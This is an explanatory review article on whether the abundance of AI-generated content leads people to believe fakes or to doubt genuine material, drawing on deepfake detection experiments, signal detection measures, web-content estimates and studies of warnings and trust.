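# Does an abundance of synthetic content make people believe too much or too little?

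## Two ways of being wrong, and how to measure them

Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video that an AI system has produced or substantially altered. Convincing fakes used to take skill and time. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, AI tools have spread so widely that anyone with a phone can make a passable news article, a photograph of an event that never happened or a recording in a politician's voice, at almost no cost. The best-known kind of synthetic content is the deepfake, which is audio, an image or video that misrepresents a real person or event but looks or sounds authentic. Much other synthetic content is harmless, and a good deal of it is accurate, such as the text of a plumber's website that a chatbot has tidied up.

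Synthetic content raises two opposite worries about belief. One is credulity, which means accepting false or fabricated content as true or authentic. The other is indiscriminate disbelief, in which people who know that anything could be fake start to doubt true and false content alike, and get no better at telling them apart. The two can occur together, even in the same person, who may believe a fabricated clip of a politician they dislike and dismiss a genuine clip of one they support.

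### Where the two fears come from

Both worries appear in *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2019), an early law-review article on the technology. It opens with a case from 2018. Emma González, a student who had survived the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, appeared in a video tearing up a shooting target. Someone altered a still image so that González seemed to be tearing up the US Constitution. The fake went viral and many people believed it, even though it was crude, the original was easy to find and journalists debunked it. Chesney and Citron reasoned that better fakes, released where nobody could check them quickly, would do far more damage. They imagined a false video of a candidate on the day before an election, and another of a police officer shooting an unarmed person in a town where tensions were already high.

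All of those harms depend on persuading people that something happened when it did not. Chesney and Citron also described the opposite harm, writing that "some of the most dangerous lies take the form of denials". A person caught on a genuine recording can call it a deepfake, and a public that has learned how good deepfakes are will find the excuse plausible. They named this benefit the liar's dividend. It grows with public education, because teaching people to distrust video also makes false denials more credible. Chesney and Citron expected prejudice to contribute too, because the existence of deepfakes gives people an excuse to reject whatever they would rather not believe. Researchers have since tested parts of this forecast by experiment.

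A fake can only deceive people who are inclined to believe what they see and hear, and the best-known account of that inclination comes from the study of lying. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, the communication researcher Timothy Levine argues that people believe what others tell them, without even considering deceit, unless something triggers suspicion. A trigger may be a known motive to lie, an odd manner, a statement the listener already knows to be wrong or a warning from a third party. In an experiment Levine published with Steven McCornack in 1990, even participants who had deliberately been made suspicious leaned towards belief, which Levine at first put down to lazy thinking. Levine reports in *When to believe lies* that, across hundreds of later experiments, participants judged 54% of messages correctly on average, where guessing would give 50%, and recognised honest messages more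 often than lies.

Levine now regards the default of believing others as sensible. Communication would break down if people had to check every remark, and most people are honest most of the time. According to UBC Press' summary of *Duped*, Levine's book on the theory, a few prolific liars do most of the deceiving. A person who believes every message will be right 95% of the time if one message in twenty is false, but only half the time if half are false. The base rate is the share of false or synthetic items among all the items a person encounters. Believing by default works well only while that rate is low.

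Abundant synthetic content could upset this arrangement in two ways. It could raise the base rate of deception, so that people who keep believing by default are wrong more often. Exposed fakes and warnings about fakes could also act as triggers, leading people to doubt content that deserves belief. But Levine based the theory on people talking to each other, and it may not apply in the same way to a video from a stranger in a feed.

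Research on news headlines supports that caution. *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 papers with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of 303 comparisons, so they could generally tell them apart. But in 203 comparisons they made slightly more errors on true news than on false news. They tended to err by doubting too much, which is the reverse of what Levine finds.

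Differences between the tests may explain part of the disagreement. Ito and Morinaga (2016), in *Effects of experimental procedures on lie recognition*, took up Levine's own point that asking participants to pick out liars can itself make them suspicious. That cannot be the whole explanation, because participants in ordinary lie-detection experiments get similar instructions and still lean towards belief. Headlines also lack the face and voice of a speaker, and readers may distrust the press in a way that they would not distrust someone in conversation.

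### Authenticity, truth and trust

The question "do people believe it?" conflates three judgements: whether a clip is synthetic, whether the claim it supports is true, and how much to trust news in general. Viewers already have some level of trust in news before they see the clip.

Whether content is authentic does not determine whether it is true. An AI-written page may give a museum's correct opening hours. Real footage of a flood ten years ago is authentic, but it deceives people when the caption places it in another country last week. Being able to spot every AI video would not protect someone from that deception. Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026) reports that Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, warned in its report on the state of UK public information that misleading use of genuine information is more common than outright fabrication.

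Some fakes involve no AI. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) reports that fact checkers struggle with voice-only recordings because the experts' tools often give no firm answer and the speaker may be a skilled human impersonator. If the speaker is an impersonator, a listener who answers "not AI" is right about the technology but wrong about who is speaking. Experimenters therefore have to define "fake" exactly, or two participants with the same opinion of a clip may give different answers.

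General trust is an even less direct measure of either error. Gulf Today also reports that 48% of the British public say political misinformation has affected their trust in institutions, including government and parliament. That figure describes an attitude and doesn't show whether those people can spot a fake or would reject a true report. Someone can think poorly of the news as a whole and still judge individual stories well, and a trusting reader can be hard to fool about a subject they know.

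### How much content is synthetic

"Abundance" can mean everything online, everything newly published, or what people actually look at. Belief depends on the last of these, which researchers have measured least.

The best figures cover text on the open web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, between January 2019 and August 2026. AI-text detectors flag some human writing and miss some machine writing. The team used texts of known origin, and pages from before 2022, when hardly anyone was publishing AI text, to estimate these error rates and correct for them. They conclude that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or revised. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with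 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

The growth is uneven across sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many important sites link to them. In the most central tier, which includes Wikimedia, Harvard and the Financial Times, 11.6% of pages contained AI text. In the least central tier, which includes small-business, local-club and personal sites, 27.5% did. Links are only a rough guide to readership, but if people spend most of their reading time on well-connected sites, 24% overstates the synthetic share of what they read.

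Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) found a much lower number by running a single detector over English-language pages. About 10% of a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026 showed strong signs of AI authorship, according to The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026). Two likely reasons for the gap are that Visokay and colleagues counted pages a model had only edited, and that Pew reported the share of pages the detector flagged without correcting for the AI text it missed. Pew's restriction to English cannot explain the gap, because Visokay's team found AI text to be more common in English than in other languages.

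Pew Research Center found signs of AI in more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. But only 10 to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and Pew cautions that these are not a random subset of the web. So a journalist looking for the AI share of the web in the summer of 2026 could cite serious research for 10%, 24% or "over a third".

The evidence on pictures and video is thinner, and the results depend largely on the sample. *Machines in the Crowd* (2025), a study of Reddit, cites earlier crowdsourced data in which AI-generated visuals made up less than 0.5% of image posts through late 2023. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) reports that in the summer of 2025, about 25% of top TikTok search results in Spain, Germany and Poland contained synthetic imagery, compared with 4.9% of Instagram results. In *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), annotators classed 177 of 500 posts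 (35%) as generated or manipulated. The researchers had collected those posts with search keywords, some of them about AI, and they acknowledge that nobody has a true figure for any platform to compare with.

None of these percentages measures how much content is false. Fact checks come closer. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues found confirmed or suspected AI in 24% of the fact checks that Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026, compared with 8% a year earlier. The checkers stated without reservation that AI was involved in only 33 of the 112 cases. They also choose claims for their reach and potential harm, so their caseload is not a random sample of what people see. In 68 of the 112 cases, part of the evidence was a visible or audible glitch, such as a soldier with three hands. Fakes without glitches are harder to prove, so some have presumably gone uncounted.

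The boldest estimate comes from Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley. In October 2026 Farid said that half of widely viewed internet content was fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. This estimate at least concerns what people look at, but it is one expert's informed guess, not a count. It would also change a great deal depending on whether "fake" includes AI cartoons or only deceptive material such as forged war videos. Deepfakes have become good enough to evade tools that Farid built to catch them, as Iowa Public Radio reported in *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026). If forensic tools miss many fakes, nobody can count them properly, and the true share could as easily be above Farid's figure as below it.

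### Telling better judgement from more doubt

The uncertainty about the base rate matters partly because a given level of suspicion does not serve people equally well everywhere. Signal detection theory shows why. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the 1950s for problems such as reading a radar screen, where an operator has to decide whether a faint blip is an aircraft or noise. The theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how ready they are to give one answer.

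Suppose a researcher shows someone a mixture of fake and real items, and the person calls each one "fake" or "real". If "fake" is the signal to detect, two shares describe the answers:

- H, the hit rate, is the share of fakes that the person calls fake.
- F, the false-alarm rate, is the share of real items that the person calls fake.

Credulity lowers H. Misplaced doubt raises F.

The theory pictures each item as arousing some degree of suspicion in the viewer. Fakes arouse more on average, but the amounts vary, so the two groups form overlapping bell curves. The viewer has a cut-off and calls everything above it fake. Discernment is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. Response bias, a general lean towards one answer whatever the item, is the position of the cut-off. Researchers calculate them as

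d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Thus z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.20) is about −0.84. A d′ of zero means that the person cannot tell fake from real at all, and a higher d′ means better discernment. A positive c means a lean towards answering "real", and a negative c means a lean towards "fake".

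The sign of c depends on what the researcher treats as the signal. Pfänder and Altay use true news, so their hit rate is the share of true stories that people accept, and a positive c indicates scepticism. Using false news as the signal would reverse the sign of c but leave d′ unchanged.

Suppose that before a course on deepfakes, a person catches 60% of fakes and wrongly rejects 20% of real items. Since z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.20) is −0.842, d′ is 1.095 and c is +0.294. After the course, the person catches 80% of fakes but also rejects 40% of real items. Since z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.40) is −0.253, d′ is still 1.095, but c is now −0.294. The cut-off has shifted while the curves have stayed where they were, so the person catches more fakes only by calling more of everything fake.

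The table compares this outcome with the one the teacher presumably hoped for, in which the person catches 80% of fakes and still rejects only 20% of real items.

| | H | F | d′ | c | Accuracy if 50% are fake | Accuracy if 5% are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.10 | +0.29 | 70% | 79% |
| After, with more suspicion | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.10 | −0.29 | 70% | 61% |
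| After, with more discernment | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0.00 | 80% | 80% |

The last two columns take the base rate into account. If half the items are fake, extra suspicion doesn't change accuracy, because the additional fakes caught equal the additional real items rejected. At a base rate of 5%, the same extra suspicion lowers accuracy. Out of 1,000 items, 50 are fake and 950 are real. Before the course, the person catches 30 fakes and rejects 190 real items, which leaves 790 correct answers. Afterwards, the person catches 40 fakes, 10 more than before, but rejects 380 real items, 190 more than before, so the number of correct answers drops to 610.

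Accuracy treats believing a fake and doubting something real as equally bad, but often they are not. Being fooled by a cloned voice that empties a bank account does more harm than briefly doubting a real holiday photograph. Still, greater suspicion can leave accuracy unchanged in a laboratory test with equal numbers of fake and real items, yet make people wrong far more often in a feed where fakes are rare.

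Measuring discernment as H minus F gives the same result in this example, since the difference is 0.40 both before the course and after it if the course only makes the person more suspicious. But this measure can mislead when suspicion is extreme. If the person caught 95% of fakes with the same d′, the false-alarm rate would be about 71% and the difference would fall to 0.24, as though the person had become less discerning. The advantage of d′ depends on both bell curves having the same width, which is only roughly true of real answers.

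A researcher who tests people only on fakes measures H but not F, and so cannot distinguish learning from blanket doubt. The person who became more suspicious and the person who became more discerning both rise from 60% to 80%, and someone who answered "fake" to every item would score 100%. Using only real items causes the opposite problem, since people who doubt more real items may also be catching many more fakes. Including both kinds is still not enough if the researcher reports only discernment, as Pfänder and Altay say evaluations of misinformation interventions have typically done. By that measure, the course had no effect on the person who became more suspicious, although that person now rejects twice as many real items as before.

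## How often people take synthetic content for real

Until about 2024, studies mostly found that people missed many deepfakes and leaned towards answering "real". *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports that Köbis and colleagues (2021) found that people could not reliably tell deepfake videos from genuine ones, and that neither awareness of the problem nor a financial reward helped. *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?* reports that people in such tests accepted 60 to 75% of real recordings as genuine and accepted high-quality deepfakes about as often. Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2022) also found that participants recognised real videos more accurately than deepfakes and tended to favour the answer "real".

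Frank and colleagues (2024) tested whether 3,002 people in several countries could tell AI-made images, audio and text from human-made ones. *What you see is not what you get anymore* reports that participants scored slightly below 50% on images, no better than guessing. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) notes that they also tended to rate AI-made items as human-made.

Kim and Kim describe research on "AI hyperrealism", in which people took some AI-generated faces, especially White ones, for human more often than they did photographs of real people. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* reports a similar pattern. Ordinary viewers correctly identified only about 31% of synthetic faces and, on average, mistook a larger share of real faces for synthetic ones. Super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, identified 41%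 of the synthetic faces but still did no better than chance overall.

### Why recent tests range from 54% to 85%

Results since 2025 are much less uniform. Kim and Kim ran an online experiment between August 2025 and January 2026 in which 1,664 adults aged 20 to 69 each judged 20 portraits as real or AI. The portraits came from a pool of 210, made up of 70 photographs of real people and two AI versions of each, one from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and one from Google's Imagen 3. Participants were right 85.2% of the time on average, and at least half of them scored 90% or more. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) later reanalysed almost the same sample in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* and found that participants barely favoured either answer.

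Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, got a very different result from a similar-looking task. The 120 images showed men and women in ordinary settings. Pavão made the fakes by running captions from real photographs through the image generator Midjourney v7 several times and keeping the most realistic results. The 165 people who played the web game averaged 54% accuracy.

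Two studies of silent video fall in between. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 clips, half of them real, and found an average accuracy of 60%. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, showed each of 973 American adults 18 clips of everyday scenes, such as people cooking or glaciers melting, and found an accuracy of 62.5%.

| | What people judged | Participants | Correct on real items | Correct on AI items |
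|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Portraits | 1,667 | 86% | 85% |
| Pavão | Photographs of people, fakes hand-picked for realism | 165 | 56% | 52% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Silent clips from three AI methods | 87 | 64% | 57% |
| Xue and colleagues | Silent clips of everyday scenes | 973 | 63% | 62% |

In all four tests, people judged real items slightly more accurately than synthetic ones, by at most seven percentage points. These participants missed fakes mainly because they could not tell the difference. Trusting whatever they saw was a much smaller factor. Sarfraz and colleagues report a bias towards assuming that clips were synthetic, but their averages don't support this. Participants answered "AI" to about 57% of the AI clips and 36% of the real ones, which is less than half of all clips. Real nature footage was an exception, as participants called slightly more than half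 of it AI.

The choice of images probably explains much of the gap between 54% and 85%. Pavão wanted the hardest cases, and argues that people who post AI photographs also pick their best attempts. Kim and colleagues describe their task as narrow and clean, with one face on the screen and one question to answer. They also gave participants four practice portraits with the correct answers before the test. Even within Pavão's set, the share of correct answers ranged from 26% on the most deceptive image to 87% on the easiest, so a different selection of pictures could have produced a very different average. *What you see is not what you get anymore* reports a much larger test, with more than 50,000 participants and a wider range of photographs. Its results fell between the other two, with 76% correct on synthetic images and 74% on authentic ones.

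Detection also depends on the generator. In the study by Sarfraz and colleagues, participants recognised 79% of the clips in which AI had animated a still picture, but only 43% of those that Google's Veo 3 had made from a written description. Kim and Kim found ChatGPT-4o's portraits harder to spot than Imagen 3's. All four tests used generators available in 2025, and people may well do worse on the newest output. However, Kim and colleagues suggest that people may be learning the tell-tale signs of AI images as they see more of them, though they say they cannot test this with their data.

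Average accuracy also depends on who took part. In the portrait experiment, accuracy was about 88% among people in their twenties and 66% among those in their sixties. The overall figure was 85% partly because the sample was young. If each decade of age had counted equally, it would have been about 79%. On phones, accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points with each year of age, or about 24 points over forty years, compared with about 9 points over forty years on computers. Small screens hide detail, but they may not be the whole reason for this difference, because participants chose their own device and few older ones used a computer.

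Skill at detecting one kind of fake may not carry over to another. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* tested the same people on faces and voices and found no significant relationship between their scores. Someone who is good at spotting fake portraits may therefore still be fooled by a phone call in a relative's cloned voice.

### When nobody mentions fakes

Everyone in those four tests knew that some of the items were fake, because the researchers asked about it every time. People scrolling through a feed get no such prompt. *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) measured how much the prompt matters, using 16 real speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden and 16 fabricated ones. When asked whether each video was a fabrication, participants correctly identified 72%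 of the deepfakes with computer-generated voices.

In a later experiment, 200 other people saw, heard or read speeches from the same set and answered only the question "What comes to mind?" They voiced suspicion about 32% of the deepfake videos and 6% of the real ones. The figures were 13% and 9% for sound alone, and 7% and 5% for written transcripts. Some people may have had doubts without writing them down, so the other 68% of answers to deepfake videos don't all indicate belief. But the large drop from 72% to 32% suggests that standard detection tests overstate how often people notice fakes in daily life.

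*Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024) describes a British experiment in which people who watched a mix of real and deepfake videos were hardly more likely to report anything unusual than people who watched only real ones. When the researchers then asked participants to pick the deepfake out of five videos, 21.6% got it right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

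Groh and colleagues also tested whether people become more suspicious when fakes are common. They showed each participant a set of speeches in which either 20% or 80% were fake, without revealing the share. Participants who saw mostly fakes were less inclined to answer "fake" than those who saw few. They correctly identified 5.8 percentage points fewer of the fakes and 7.2 points more of the real speeches. Groh and colleagues think that people generally don't expect a very high share of fakes, so they hold back from answering "fake" when that answer seems to come up too often. Each participant judged only 20 speeches and didn't learn the correct answers until the end. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that an abundance of fakes will automatically make people more suspicious, at least if nobody tells them which items were false.

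### Missing a fake and believing its message

Groh and colleagues tested only whether people could tell if a politician had really given a speech, not whether they believed what it said. A person can mistake a forged speech for a real one and still disbelieve its claims. In the first experiment, participants were more accurate when the format was more realistic. They judged 57% of the transcripts correctly, 81% of the audio recordings and 86% of the videos with sound and no subtitles. The extra detail gave them more chances to notice something wrong.

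Earlier experiments that Groh and colleagues review suggest that deepfake video does not make a false story much more persuasive. A deepfake of a Dutch politician persuaded people no more than the same words did in writing. In another experiment, people who watched deepfakes were no more likely to form false memories than people who read the same false news. However, those deepfakes are several years old and had visible flaws that could give them away. Some viewers of the Dutch one mentioned the politician's unnatural mouth movements.

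Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, tested whether flaws in picture or sound make a video less credible. They made an educational video about viruses and ran three experiments on it with American adults in 2023. In the first, they laid a ghostly second copy of the picture over the original. Viewers rated the clear version 6.2 out of 7 for credibility and the distorted one 5.8, although the presenter said the same things in both. The second experiment used a fainter ghosting effect, an echo on the voice or a one-second delay in the sound. None of these significantly lowered credibility compared with the untouched video.

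In the third, Wegmann and colleagues used AI to replace the presenter's face, voice or both. Only the version with both replaced was significantly less credible than the original (5.64 against 6.18). About 54% of the people who saw that version said the video had been altered, but on average viewers still found it quite credible. They also learned as much from it as from the original. Finding it credible was sensible, because the lesson about viruses was accurate regardless of who seemed to present it.

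The credibility score averages viewers' ratings of how "accurate", "authentic" and "believable" the video was, so someone who thought the face was fake but the facts were right would give it a middling score. The results still show that visible flaws can slightly reduce trust in a video. Newer generators leave fewer flaws, so this small protection is likely to shrink.

Readers of a text have no face or voice to help them tell whether it is synthetic. *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news* (Stefkovics and Gere, 2026) surveyed 27,000 people in 27 European countries. Each participant saw eight short news items about Russia's war in Ukraine, without being told whether a person or AI had written them. Half the items were true and half were false, and AI had written half of the true ones and half of the false ones. Participants rated 57% of the true items and 34%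 of the false ones as mostly or completely real.

Participants rated 47% of AI-written items and 44% of human-written ones as real, so AI authorship made almost no difference. The small gap was in the opposite direction from Stefkovics and Gere's prediction that people would find AI news less credible. The same was true of the false items alone, both in countries bordering Russia or Ukraine and in the rest. Earlier studies had conflicting results. Stefkovics and Gere report that Spitale and colleagues found that people rated false tweets by GPT-3, an early language model, as more accurate than human ones, while Bashardoust and colleagues found that people rated AI-written fake news about COVID-19 as less accurate. The European survey used only eight items on a single subject, so it can't show how persuasive AI-written stories could be if someone tested many versions.

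Participants accepted one in three false items, which is a lot, but they also failed to accept 43% of the true ones. They therefore erred more often by doubting than by believing, as did participants in the studies that Pfänder and Altay pooled. If AI-written falsehoods are about as believable as human ones, the main danger comes from their quantity.

### Confidence and sharing

Someone who takes a fake for real can also pass it on. Xue and colleagues showed participants clips made with Veo 3, Midjourney and OpenAI's Sora 2, along with matching real footage. Before the test, participants predicted their score and how they would rank among 100 American adults. After each clip, they judged whether it was real, then rated how certain they were and how likely they would be to share it in a chat with family or friends.

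Participants overrated their rank by 12.8 places out of 100 on average. They expected to score 62% on average and scored 62.5%, but the averages were close because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. The weakest group, roughly a quarter of the sample, expected 59% and scored 45%, while the strongest expected 64% and scored 82%.

Xue and colleagues then examined how three kinds of overconfidence related to willingness to share videos. People who overrated their score, overrated their rank or were too certain of individual answers all reported more willingness to share. When the researchers put all three into one model, only excess certainty about individual answers still had a clear link with sharing. People with more of this excess certainty were more willing to share videos they believed were human-made and less willing to share videos they believed were AI-generated.

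This would help to explain how fakes spread, because a person who is sure that an AI clip is genuine has no reason to hesitate or add a caveat. But the evidence is correlational, and people may simply feel surer about clips they like. The measure is also imperfect, because it subtracts one from a person's certainty about each video if they answered correctly, so a higher score can reflect either more certainty or more wrong answers. Willingness to share was low overall, at 2.4 on a scale of 1 to 7. The clips were also harmless, so the study didn't test whether people would share something like a forged confession or a fake bomb attack.

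Confidence is sometimes justified. In Kim and Kim's portrait experiment, people who felt more able to detect AI images were better at detecting them. Xue and colleagues similarly found that people who rated their own AI literacy highly were better at the task, but they also overestimated themselves more.

### Influence that survives a warning

A fake may affect people who know it is fake as well as those who fail to notice. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested this in three experiments. In the first, 75 people read a warning that they were about to see a deepfake, then watched what looked like a hidden-camera recording of John Carter, a fictional local official, admitting to taking a bribe. A control group of 100 watched a version in which slot machine noise covered the incriminating words.

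Both groups then rated Carter's guilt from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". A fake confession is not evidence of guilt or innocence, so 0 was the sensible answer for anyone who believed the warning. The warned group averaged 0.87 and the control group −0.40. Of the 75 people who read the warning, 52 said they thought the video was a deepfake, but 28 of those 52 still judged Carter guilty because of what the video showed.

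The other two experiments included people who saw the deepfake without a warning, and in both, warnings clearly reduced the video's influence but left much of it in place. In the second experiment, 86.5% of unwarned viewers judged Carter guilty based on the video, compared with 47% of those who had read that it was a deepfake. In the third, where a fictional vegan influencer confessed to having eaten meat, the equivalent figures were 87.5% and 56%. Half of the 30 warned viewers who accepted that this video was fake still relied on it.

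Carter does not exist, and participants knew almost nothing about him except what the video showed. Some may have treated the confession as part of the plot, as a cinema audience accepts that a character is a murderer, which could explain part of this result. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that showing a fake video within a fictional scenario may have confused participants about what counted as evidence, though nothing in their written explanations suggested that it had. An experiment about a real person, with real facts to weigh against the fake, would be more convincing.

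*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,250 people in each. Participants read a briefing about a fictional hit-and-run crash. Most then watched a deepfake of a witness who named a local politician as the driver, while a control group saw no video. In both experiments, viewers who had read a deepfake warning still rated the politician as guiltier than the control group did. The second experiment added a voiceover that described the witness as a publicity-seeker with convictions for fraud. Together, the warning and the voiceover removed only about half of the effect the video had when it carried no warning and presented the witness as a respected doctor.

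Spearing and colleagues suggest that people dislike having a gap in their account of an event. The briefing described a crash and a driver who fled, and only the deepfake named a culprit, so rejecting the video meant going back to not knowing who did it. The wording of the warning may also have contributed. Participants were told that the content was "likely to be false", which left some chance that the accusation was true, so a viewer who became slightly more suspicious of the politician was not necessarily being irrational.

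Feelings about a person may be harder to correct than beliefs about a video. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are* reports on experiments with American and Dutch participants. Fact-checks made people less likely to believe the footage was real but did not repair the politicians' reputations. The negative feelings had largely faded by the end of the week, so a fake that appears a day or two before a vote is more worrying than one that circulates months earlier.

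## Whether exposure to fakes makes people doubt true content

Fakes can also change how people judge the genuine content around them. Testing this requires a baseline, because people doubted plenty of true news long before AI made fakes easy to make. The largest baseline comes from *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, in which Pfänder and Altay pooled 303 results from 67 papers.

### How much people doubted already

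The papers used different rating scales, so Pfänder and Altay expressed each gap in standard deviations (Cohen's d). The gap between participants' ratings of true and false news was 1.12, which psychologists would call large. The participants' lean towards doubt was 0.32, which is small.

The smaller figure comes from comparing the average error on false news with the average error on true news. Stories were rated from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and the error is the distance from the correct rating. In the unweighted data, false stories averaged 0.36 and true ones 0.60, so the average error was 0.36 on false news and 0.40 on true news. Some of that error is only caution, since a reader who rates a true story 0.7 believes it but still has an error of 0.3.

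In the 22 papers for which Pfänder and Altay had each participant's individual ratings, 59% of people leaned towards doubt and 35% towards belief. The choice of news items also matters. Most of the papers took their false stories from fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact, which may favour claims that are easy to recognise as false. Three American papers instead used headlines collected automatically as news outlets published them, which participants and either fact-checkers or the researchers rated soon afterwards. The 10,170 people in those studies were worse than average at telling true from false, and they leaned towards belief.

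The baseline is also limited evidence about AI. Only two of the 67 papers used false news written by AI, and more than half of the results come from text-only headlines. Adding a picture made people somewhat more sceptical, perhaps because the item then looked like a social media post.

Politics made a bigger difference than any of this. When news suited their own side, participants showed no clear lean towards belief or doubt. When it suited the other side, their lean towards doubt was 0.78 standard deviations greater. They told true from false about equally well in both cases. In signal detection terms, they applied a stricter cut-off to unwelcome news, so they doubted it more whether it was true or false.

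In March 2024 the Israeli news presenter Jonny Gould posted a recording in which Sudan's army chief, General al-Burhan, seemed to order soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Investigators at Beam Reports found that AI had generated it. According to *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), commenters generally distrusted the post, but only 10.3% of the comments mentioned AI. Most of the distrust arose because the post clashed with the commenters' politics. The commenters who distrusted the recording were right, but the same reasoning would have led them to reject a genuine one.

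### What one deepfake does

In 2018 BuzzFeed released a video in which a synthetic Barack Obama insults Donald Trump, before a split screen reveals that the comedian Jordan Peele is supplying the voice. The communication researchers Vaccari and Chadwick used the video in the first experiment on whether deepfakes create doubt, and summarised the experiment in a 2020 Washington Post article, *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*. Each of 2,005 British adults watched one of three versions: a four-second clip of the insult, a 26-second clip that also stopped before the reveal, or the full video. The researchers then asked them whether Obama had ever called Trump the name used in the video.

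About one person in six said yes, and the share was nearly the same in all three groups, even among people who had seen the reveal. More people answered "I don't know" after the four-second clip (35%) and the 26-second clip (37%) than after the full video (27.5%). The shortened clips therefore left more than twice as many people uncertain as deceived. Uncertain people also reported less trust in news on social media, even after Vaccari and Chadwick accounted for their earlier trust in it.

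This is weaker evidence of harm than it may sound. Every participant saw some version of the deepfake, so the reveal may have reduced uncertainty rather than the shortened clips increasing it. "I don't know" is also a defensible answer about what Obama might have said in private. The implied loss of trust was tiny, at about 0.015 points on a four-point scale, because watching a shortened clip raised uncertainty by 8.5 percentage points and uncertain people scored 0.175 points lower on trust. Something other than uncertainty may explain even that loss, because the experiment randomized which video people watched but could not randomize whether they felt uncertain.

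The newspaper headline went beyond what the experiment measured, because the question about trust covered only news on social media. In *New article*, Chadwick (2020) advised readers to ignore the headline and said the editors had changed it without the researchers' approval. In the article itself, Vaccari and Chadwick warned of a spiral in which uncertainty leads to distrust, distrust leads to cynicism, and cynicism makes people careless about what they share. Their experiment tested only the link from uncertainty to distrust.

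People may react more strongly when they learn that a fake has fooled them. In *After Deception*, Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou (2024) gave 951 people in Germany either a real or a fake item as audio, ordinary video or 360-degree video, and took measurements before and after telling them whether it was real. Among people who had received a fake, media credibility fell in all three formats. It did not fall among those who had received a real item, but even they lost some confidence in their ability to tell real media from fake.

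People understandably lose confidence after a fake fools them, but those who saw a real item lost confidence too, presumably because the study reminded them how good fakes can be. People who feel less sure might check more carefully, or they might stop trying to tell real from fake.

Groh and colleagues tested more directly whether seeing one fake makes people doubt other items. In their experiment with 200 people who were asked only "What comes to mind?", they randomly assigned some to start with an obvious deepfake, in which a man's face and glasses transform on screen. The rest saw it at the end. Seeing it first raised the share of real speeches that people voiced suspicion about by 6.3 percentage points, a large increase given that people suspected only about 5 to 9% of real items across the experiment. Suspicion of the fabricated speeches rose by 7.4 points, but that increase fell just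 short of statistical significance.

A single obvious fake raised people's suspicion of real speeches almost as much as it raised their suspicion of fakes. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing indiscriminate disbelief. But the effect appeared within one short session, and people still did not suspect most real speeches.

### When most of what people see is false

Seeing many fakes might affect people differently from seeing one memorable fake. Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2024), in *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust and Fuels Overconfidence*, tested this in two online experiments with 2,735 Americans. They randomly assigned each person to a set of headlines of which 17%, 33%, 50%, 66% or 83% were false. Participants rated the accuracy of about 18 headlines each (49,158 ratings in all), so someone in the lowest group saw around three false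 headlines and someone in the highest around fifteen.

Altay and colleagues found that people who saw a higher share of false headlines trusted the news less afterwards. These people did not rate the headlines as any less accurate, and they were no better or worse at telling true from false, but they became more overconfident in their ability to do so. The researchers concluded that exposure to false news may do harm by eroding trust and increasing overconfidence, without making people believe more falsehoods.

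A 2023 preprint of the same work reached a different conclusion about the headlines. In it, Altay and colleagues reported that people who saw more false news became more sceptical in their ratings and more likely to mistake true news for false. Both versions describe 2,735 participants and the same five proportions, so the difference presumably lies in the analysis. An effect that appears in one analysis but not the next is unlikely to be large, and it would be unwise to cite the preprint as proof that fakes destroy belief in true news.

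The rise in overconfidence seems to conflict with Weikmann's team's finding that participants became less sure of themselves. One possible reason is that people in the German study learned whether the item was real. Finding out that a convincing recording was fake gives people a reason to doubt their own judgment, while dismissing a dozen silly headlines may make them more confident in it.

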